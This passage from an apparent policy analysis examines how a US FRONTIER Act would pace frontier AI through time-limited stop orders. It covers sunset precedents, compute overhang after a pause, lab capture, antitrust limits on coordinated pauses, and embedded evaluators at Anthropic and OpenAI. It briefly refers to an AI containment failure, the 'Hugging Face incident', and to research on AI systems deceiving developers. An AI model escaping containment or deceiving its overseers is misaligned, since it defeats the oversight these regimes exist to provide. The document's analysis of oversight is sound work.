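The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and the provisional order ends when he does. He can therefore hold a model back for at most 135 days without renewing an order: 45 under the provisional order and 90 under the final one. A developer can shorten this slightly by requesting a hearing. The secretary must decide it within 30 days, and the provisional order lapses seven days after his decision if it has not already ended, so a request on day 1 moves the latest possible end of the provisional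 order from day 45 to day 38.

Developers replace frontier models faster than that. Anthropic revealed one Claude Mythos model on 7 April 2026, and customers had a newer one, Mythos 5, by 12 June, 66 days later. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, 97 to 127 days later. An order that ran its full term would probably keep a model off the market until its developer had a better one to sell.

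The order might also cover the better model, because it extends to any later model that the developer trains in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs or weights, unless the secretary provides otherwise. Without this rule, a developer could escape an order by retraining the model and renaming it. But the secretary made his finding about one model, and the order could restrict a successor that nobody has assessed. A renewal should at least list the successors it covers and give reasons for each.

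The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding on the current facts for each renewal. Holding a model back for a full year would take three renewals, by days 135, 225 and 315. A court can review each one, but the bill gives the developer no new hearing in the department, and no other official has to agree. American experience with this kind of renewal is not encouraging. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president announces that it will continue. Presidents have continued the emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, for more than four decades.

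As written, the duty to lift an order early is stronger. It applies to all or part of an order, and it covers dangers that pass for reasons unrelated to the developer, such as water companies fixing the software that a model could attack. However, the secretary writes the conditions and judges whether the developer has met them, and the section sets no consequence if the secretary misses the 14-day deadline for answering an application.

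The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions no expiry date for the Act, and the sections on emergency orders and state laws contain none. An earlier draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). So Congress would never have to reconsider whether the secretary should have the power to issue emergency orders, although he would have to justify the orders themselves every few months.

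### What an expiry date changes

Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) points out that a temporary law formally differs from a permanent one only in what happens if legislators do nothing. In practice this matters a great deal, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Alexander Hamilton relied on the difference when he defended the constitutional rule that Congress may not fund an army for more than two years. He argued that legislators would have to vote again in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would have a regular chance to raise the alarm.

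Gersen also expects temporary laws to be better informed. When legislators vote on renewal, they can use what they have learned since the first vote, and any panic that distorted it has had time to fade. An industry that will need their goodwill again in a few years also has more reason to tell them the truth. These advantages are largest when the first decision is likely to be wrong, but a permanent law is better when that decision is likely to be right, because a renewal vote mainly risks losing a good law. A rule about frontier AI written in 2026 is more likely to be wrong than most first decisions, so on this reasoning a pacing power should expire.

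Other scholars doubt that legislators use the opportunity. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) denies that sunset clauses tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. *Snoozing Democracy* (Kouroutakis and Ranchordás 2016) observes that temporary measures adopted in a crisis often outlast it. Gersen's own examples are mixed. Congress kept extending a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring, but let a ban on assault weapons expire in 2004. Every deadline also gives interest groups a reason to lobby, and Gersen notes that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals with these groups than from one permanent deal.

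American states have tried sunset laws on a large scale since Colorado adopted one in 1976. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a statistical study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who found that real GDP per person rose by about 27% on average within ten years after a state adopted such a law. That estimate is far too large to take at face value, and it shrinks when they leave out states without a good comparison. They also found, more believably, that reviews of state agencies seem to have achieved most in the early cycles and became routine once agencies learned how to survive them.

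The law that returns at expiry also matters. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal votes and concludes that they depend on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return, rather than on the temporary policy. For pacing, expiry would bring back the situation of June 2026. If the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders expired, its ban on using other laws against an imminent catastrophic risk would expire with it, and officials could go back to export orders like the one against Anthropic. A president who preferred such orders could restore that option by vetoing the renewal.

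### Surveillance powers that expire

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set about half of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Legislators needed a short extension to agree on a renewal, which made nearly all of those powers permanent in March 2006. One exception was section 215, which let the government demand business records and later became the legal basis for the NSA's mass collection of telephone records.

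Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, while the telephone programme was still secret. In 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks and the oversight board's critical report, Congress let the power lapse for a day, then renewed it but ended the mass collection. In March 2020 legislators could not agree on another renewal, and the power expired. The sunset clause led to reform when the public knew how officials had used the power. The public would need the same kind of information before a vote to renew pacing powers, including a record of the provisional orders that the FRONTIER Act does not require the secretary to publish.

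Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, Republican defections defeated a five-year renewal and an 18-month one. The House passed a three-year version by 235 votes to 191 on 29 April, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). A day later Congress instead extended the law for another 45 days, which the House approved by 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). On 11 June the House voted down a further extension, and the law was about to lapse for the first time, as EPIC reported in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

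Distrust of those who would use the power contributed to the deadlock. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The collection continued anyway because a court authorises it for a year at a time, and each authorisation stays valid for its full term even if the statute lapses (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The current authorisation runs until 17 March 2027. Some legislators worried that companies would go to court to stop handing over data, though people on all sides thought such challenges would probably fail.

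By November, supporters were trying to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to act quickly because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. The deadline gave reformers a chance they would otherwise have lacked, but it also led their opponents to seek renewal with little debate. Congress had still not renewed the law on 20 November.

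A year-long tail like this one would protect a pacing regime less well than it protects section 702 surveillance. A section 702 authorisation covers whole categories of foreign intelligence, so agencies can keep using it as new targets appear, while a stop order covers only the models it names. If the statute lapsed, existing orders could run to their end, but the secretary could not issue a new one for an unrelated model that a company finished the following week.

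### The pause on gain-of-function research

A closer precedent for stopping research comes from virology. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible among mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

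The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. An advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, but officials took another 19 months to finish the policy, and the pause ended on 19 December 2017 after 38 months. The health department replaced it with a standing review. A panel of officials would examine proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department funded them, and could recommend approval, conditions or refusal.

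This was a reasonable way to end a pause, because the government required a review before work could resume. The review was less convincing. Scientists complained that the panel kept its membership and reasoning secret. Only a handful of projects reached the panel in its first five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that funders had too little guidance on which proposals to send. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause until officials had written another policy.

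Tying the end of the restriction to a finished policy avoided a sudden lapse, but the delay harmed only the scientists and nobody in government. A pacing regime that lifted a restriction only when officials had completed a safety standard would have the same defect, and 38 months spans several generations of AI models. A backstop date would have helped. For example, a rule could have required the administration to ask Congress for more time if the policy was not ready after 18 months.

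The virology pause is poor evidence about what happens when a restriction on AI ends. It covered about twenty projects that depended on federal grants. AI companies can also stockpile chips during a restriction, which virologists cannot do with experiments.

### The rebound after a restriction ends

Rapid AI progress strengthens the case both for and against short time limits. A restriction written for one generation of models may make little sense for the next, and the compute figure in a statute goes out of date within a few years. But if capabilities are rising quickly, a power with a fixed end date may lapse just when officials most need it. And unless a restriction also limits what companies can accumulate, ending it may release the overhang that Carlsmith warns about.

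Suppose a developer is barred from training a new frontier model but keeps buying chips and improving its algorithms. Each year its compute doubles, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, in line with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The table shows the possible increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) between a model trained just before the restriction and the developer's first model after it.

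| Length of restriction | More compute | Better algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 days | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 9 times | 36 times |

Without the restriction, the developer would have reached the same level by the same date, but through several intermediate models. Researchers could have studied each one, and the public could have adapted gradually. The restriction replaces those steps with a single jump. The delay is still valuable if people use it to improve safeguards, but a year of waiting followed by a sixfold leap could be more dangerous than steady progress.

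These figures are probably too high, because researchers need to train large models to test many of their ideas, and a restriction would slow that research. A company might also buy fewer chips if it could not train with them. On the other hand, the table leaves out training data that a company could generate in the meantime.

A known end date makes the problem worse. Gersen warns that firms may put off costly changes if they expect a temporary rule to lapse. Similarly, a developer that knew when a restriction would end could spend the time preparing its next training run instead of improving its safeguards. If the same date applied to every developer, they would all start their runs at once, each afraid of falling behind.

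A regulator can spread the jump out by lifting a restriction in steps. After a one-year restriction, it could let each new model use at most twice the effective compute of the last one that passed its tests, and require 45 days between models. The developer in the example would be limited to 2, 4 and then 8 times its old level. The limit would stop binding at the fourth model, 135 days after the restart, because the developer would be allowed 16 times its old level but have resources for only about 12. This adds four and a half months to the restriction but gives people three intermediate models to test. Enforcing the limit also requires measuring algorithmic progress, which is much harder than counting chips, so the regulator might have to limit gains in capability scores instead.

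### Designs for renewal

Automatic lapse suits a stop order. The official who issued it knows the deadline and has the evidence at hand, so if he doesn't renew it, he has probably lost interest or can no longer support the finding. Automatic lapse suits a statute less well, because hundreds of legislators have to agree to renew it in time. In August, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act was still pressing for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

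A mandatory vote keeps leaders from avoiding the subject, and the statute can let any member force one by a certain date. The wording of the question also matters a lot. Global Democracy Coalition's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* distinguishes positive authorisation, in which a measure ends unless legislators approve it, from negative authorisation, in which it continues unless they object. The National Emergencies Act shows how weak the negative kind can be. It requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but neither chamber voted on ending one until 2019. When both chambers then voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and they lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. A pacing power should therefore end unless legislators vote to continue it.

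Another design requires a larger majority for each renewal, so that a government with a narrow majority cannot make an emergency permanent. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers should need a simple majority at first, then 60% for the next two months, then 70% and finally 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for any later one.

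It assumes, however, that the danger declines with time, which may be false for AI. The votes on section 702 also suggest that high thresholds may favour brief extensions that settle nothing. A 60% rule for all 435 members of the House would require 261 votes, exactly what the 45-day extension received in April, while the three-year version with new safeguards got only 235. A better approach is to require more bodies to agree, instead of more votes. The secretary could issue an order alone, but the first renewal would need the agreement of a second body, such as a panel of scientists, and each later one the approval of a court.

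An order can also expire when the model passes a stated test. This gives the developer a reason to fix the problem instead of waiting, and restrictions on a dangerous model don't lapse merely because a date has arrived. But a company may be unable to pass for reasons outside its control. If nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak, an order that lasts until the model resists all of them amounts to a permanent ban. The FRONTIER Act sensibly ends an order when the model passes a test or on a set date, whichever comes first. For the test to be effective, somebody other than the secretary should decide whether the model has passed. If the secretary doesn't answer an application within 14 days, the developer should be able to take it straight to that person.

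Congress could set expiry dates for some of the statute's powers and not others, as it did in the PATRIOT Act. Reporting duties and independent verification need to last a long time, because few firms will hire scarce engineers to verify AI models if the requirement might end in two years. The power to stop a model is more dangerous and should expire, and three years seems about right. Developers' first safety frameworks and audits would not be due until a year after the statute passed, so a two-year limit would leave legislators only one year of experience to judge. Six months before the power expired, the secretary would have to publish a record of every order he had issued, including those he had let lapse.

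If Congress still missed the deadline, existing orders would continue until they expired. For six months, the secretary could issue new provisional orders lasting up to 45 days, but no final orders, and the ban on using other laws would stay in force. He could therefore still stop a dangerous model for a few weeks, but the deadlock would not give him or the president more power.

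## Keeping the largest laboratories from capturing the regime

Every vote to renew a power over frontier models would give developers another chance to lobby for a version that suits them. Capture means steering a public power towards the interests of those it regulates, or of the officials who hold it. A company can do this by lobbying legislators, but also by drafting the rules, supplying the only experts and data, paying the assessors, hiring the officials, or supporting requirements that it can afford and its rivals can't.

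### The theory of capture and the evidence

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each of a few firms, while its cost is spread over millions of customers who have little reason to organise. Frontier AI fits this description well, because half a dozen very rich companies would benefit from such a rule at everyone else's expense.

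Almost every rule benefits some company, so people can allege capture in almost any case. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and worked to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. Only strong capture is a reason to abolish a regime rather than repair it.

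The best-known study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, 10 described influence over academic research, and nine described control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none, whereas critics of pacing usually fear that the largest laboratories will obtain rules too burdensome for anyone else to meet. The interviews show where companies could influence policy, but they do not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

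In federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of lobbying in 2025, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively the year before. Meta reported about $26 million. Much larger sums go into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation and counts OpenAI's president among its backers, raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Because the largest laboratories are paying to move policy in different directions, capture by the winning faction is more likely than capture by the whole industry.

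### Reading OpenAI's blueprint for its channels of influence

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law contains most of these channels, usually in clauses that look harmless. Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that presenting a complete draft as urgent encourages Congress to adopt it instead of working out its own. The blueprint also limits "safety" to catastrophic risks. Khan finds this defensible but convenient, because it leaves out the privacy, discrimination and fraud rules that impose continuing costs on a company with products to sell.

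Khan considers measurement most important. CAISI, the federal testing body, would work with developers on methods for tracking recursive self-improvement and would rely on figures they supply. The benchmark determines what counts as dangerous, so Khan considers defining it a more durable source of influence than the statute itself. She accepts that CAISI needs the laboratories' expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. Her concern has a precedent in Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the main committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies.

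Hiring is harder to fix because hardly anyone outside the frontier laboratories knows how to evaluate a frontier model. Khan therefore considers staff movement in both directions between the laboratories and CAISI close to unavoidable. The blueprint proposes fast hiring and temporary government posts, but doesn't mention recusal rules or cooling-off periods (a wait before officials may work for a company they supervised).

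The blueprint would have companies hire and pay their own auditors. Khan questions whether the auditors need to be private. Governments usually certify private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government staff could start sooner and would not depend on the companies for fees. This is a good argument against the blueprint's default, although government auditing would also give officials more power.

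Khan compares the audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Whether this entrenches the incumbents depends on where the threshold is and who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither. If compliance cost a company $30 million over three years, that would be 0.3% of the spending of a developer that has put $10 billion into AI, 3% for one that has spent $1 billion, and 30% for one that has spent $100 million. The blueprint would also stop federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Khan notes that if few companies could get such an evaluation, agencies might have to buy from a short list of incumbents.

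### Whether the leaders want to freeze their lead

When Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, some researchers saw the call as a business strategy. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days before. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". On this view, a slowdown that holds every company to its present pace benefits whichever company is ahead.

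Supporters reply that the proposed thresholds spare small firms. A start-up that trains modest models would have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act, and even a developer above the compute threshold would not face the audit until it had spent $1 billion. They can add that slowing down is an odd way to protect a lead, since it gives competitors time to catch up.

The point about small firms is true but is only a partial answer to the charge. A start-up with $50 million poses little threat to a leading laboratory. The dangerous rival is a company with several billion dollars and a model one generation behind, and the thresholds apply to it. Amodei could also sincerely fear a catastrophe while running a company that would profit from the remedy.

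A company would make the same speeches under either motive, so the details of the rules it supports are better evidence of which one it has. Suppose the leader scores 170 on a capability index and a rival scores 160. If the law capped each company's gain at 10 points a year, the leader could keep its 10-point lead indefinitely. If the law instead set a common ceiling that started at 170 and rose by 10 points a year, a rival improving by 14 points a year would catch up in two and a half years. A leader that accepted the common ceiling would therefore be giving up some of the advantage it could protect by lobbying for the individual cap.

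Three other kinds of evidence would help:

- whether a company still supports pacing after it falls behind
- whether it asks officials in private for the same rules it defends in public
- whether it accepts an assessor that it did not choose and cannot dismiss

Present evidence neither proves nor refutes the charge of capture. Anthropic has given something up for its position by delaying its next training run by at least six weeks, but its 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a small concession. No laboratory has accepted an assessor on those terms. Congress has not passed a pacing law, so nobody can yet show that a company shaped one in its own favor.

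### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

A company that wants everyone to slow down risks breaking antitrust law if it arranges the slowdown with its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds per se, meaning without considering any justification. The standard example is an agreement to limit output, such as three bakeries agreeing to bake less bread, which raises the price.

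In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a coordinated pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger is dealt with and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

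The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause might be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. (METR now has assessment agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of this version already exists, without the power to trigger a pause.)

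A pause works only if the companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defection, but each of these steps helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

A safety argument may not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous buildings, treating it as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the harms could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

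Courts have good reasons to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow a technology. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. In both cases, the alleged agreement slowed technology that would have protected the public. A pact to slow AI could similarly discourage a company from developing a safer design that its rivals did not have.

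Companies and governments have several ways around the problem:

| Route | Antitrust risk | Who writes the terms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitments | Low | Each company | Rivals can ignore them. |
| Agreement that officials supervise without a statute | High | The companies, with officials | Officials' approval does not bind private plaintiffs or states. |
| Agreement under a statutory exemption | Low, within its limits | The companies, subject to approval | It can become cover for ordinary collusion. |
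| Statutory duty to slow down | Very low | Congress and an agency | Congress may take years to pass it. |

Unilateral commitments, such as OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's 14-day wait, are lawful as long as each company makes them independently. A public offer to slow down if others do is legally riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to suggest terms for ending a price war. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so. That statement is easier to defend because it was addressed to governments as well as rivals. Companies may also jointly petition the government for a slowdown, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961.

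Supervision by officials does not necessarily protect companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. Trump's sponsorship of the White House Accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they added a promise to slow down. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants them to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but not about others who could sue them.

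The Defense Production Act of 1950 has safeguards worth copying in a statutory antitrust exemption for laboratories that agree to slow development. The Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over some voluntary agreements that serve national defence. A federal official chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, which are transcribed in full, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would serve the purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Using the Act itself to slow production would invite a legal challenge, because Congress wrote the procedure mainly to increase production in an emergency.

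In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can collaborate on safety. The Institute for Security and Technology reads this as a request for an antitrust safe harbour. Existing exemptions for cybersecurity cover narrow facts, such as the signature of a particular attack. The blueprint would extend protection to evaluation methods and best practices, and companies could use the same channel to agree on release dates and thresholds.

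Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when they cross specified thresholds, though he thinks this is unlikely soon. Such a law would be the best protection against capture, because legislators would write the terms instead of the companies. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal command is not a conspiracy. The FRONTIER Act therefore needs no antitrust clause for its stop orders, but it doesn't protect developers that want to agree on something stricter. Congress could add a narrow exemption for sharing incident reports and verifying each other's compliance, and leave the pace to the statute.

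### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Verifying that a developer is complying with any of these arrangements depends on what assessors can find out and report. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside assessors access since September, on different terms.

In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Under Anthropic's own test of independence, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what the six evaluators publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

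In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a pilot with four companies earlier that year, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had redacted nothing important except where the report said so. Anthropic said in November that it had redacted the evidence because it could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing, but outsiders need the same evidence to judge how urgent pacing is. Because METR has the right to disclose redactions, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

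OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer. Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before findings were published. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise.

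The table compares the terms for a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act with the two sets of terms that evaluators have described in most detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR. | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each staff member. | The developer chooses from licensed verifiers. |
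| Money | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace. | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. | The bill doesn't say who pays, and leaves conflict rules to regulations. |
| Access | Like an employee's. | A handful of models and selected records for six weeks. OpenAI decides on requests for more. | Everything reasonably necessary for the assessment. |
| Publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto. | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models used only internally. | The developer publishes a redacted copy. The government gets the full report. |

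The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction for pacing, because recursive self-improvement would happen with those models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, accepted a similar compromise. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six at OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". The team may not publish what it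 learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. But OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction or refusal limits its conclusions.

Apollo must inform OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

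Under the other two agreements, METR will set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence, but a company that might buy its assessor is still a poor choice of client.

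Contracts are only one of the things that can weaken an outside evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to it.

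Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors have a mixed record. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed described seeing capture set in within three weeks. Those supervisors were public employees whom no bank could dismiss, so embedded evaluators without that protection are probably at greater risk of capture.

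But Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement entirely. NPR reports that METR's November findings prompted new calls for regulation, and outsiders would have learned much less if Anthropic had kept METR out. Evaluators embedded on these terms are a useful source of information, but they should not be a regime's only source.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who tell them where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse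 the company of putting its own interests before safety.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR. He says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

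*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. The known facts don't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for raising concerns. A company that has just had a containment failure has good reason to control who discusses the details, and outsiders have not seen the investigation. But other employees haven't seen it either, so they cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator might cost them their jobs. They may be about as reluctant to talk whether or not OpenAI punished anyone for raising concerns.

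A statute could remove that uncertainty by protecting any disclosure an employee makes to a licensed verifier or the regulator, and by requiring a company that dismisses that employee to prove it would have done so anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology counts whistleblower protection among the easiest parts of OpenAI's blueprint to enact, because financial law offers tested models. But it warns that the blueprint never defines the "severe risks" that employees could safely report. The FRONTIER Act would let the public report safety incidents confidentially but contains no protection against retaliation.

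### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has stronger rules for verifiers than either laboratory has for its evaluators. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and audit its own staff for conflicts of interest. It loses the licence if a later change compromises that independence. It also has a reason to be strict, because it can lose the licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

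The verifier must also send each report to the developer and the under secretary for AI security at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it.

The main weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier. For the separate annual audit of large developers, the bill bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result, but it leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to regulations. Even a fixed fee can encourage leniency, because a strict verifier may not get the next contract. The bill doesn't limit how long a verifier may serve one developer or say when the developer may dismiss it.

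The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they have enough capacity, what keeps others out of the market and how independent they are. Its first report is due a year after the Act passes. The licensing rules are due within 180 days, and developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable licence is issued. If the department issued that licence on day 180, no developer would need a verifier before day 545. The first report would cover a period when almost no developers were required to hire one, so Congress would have to wait for the second to learn much about capture.

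### Pooled fees, random assignment and other remedies

The best evidence on how to pay assessors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment there. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

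The experiment tested these changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk. But the incentives are very similar to those of a verifier that wants to keep its client.

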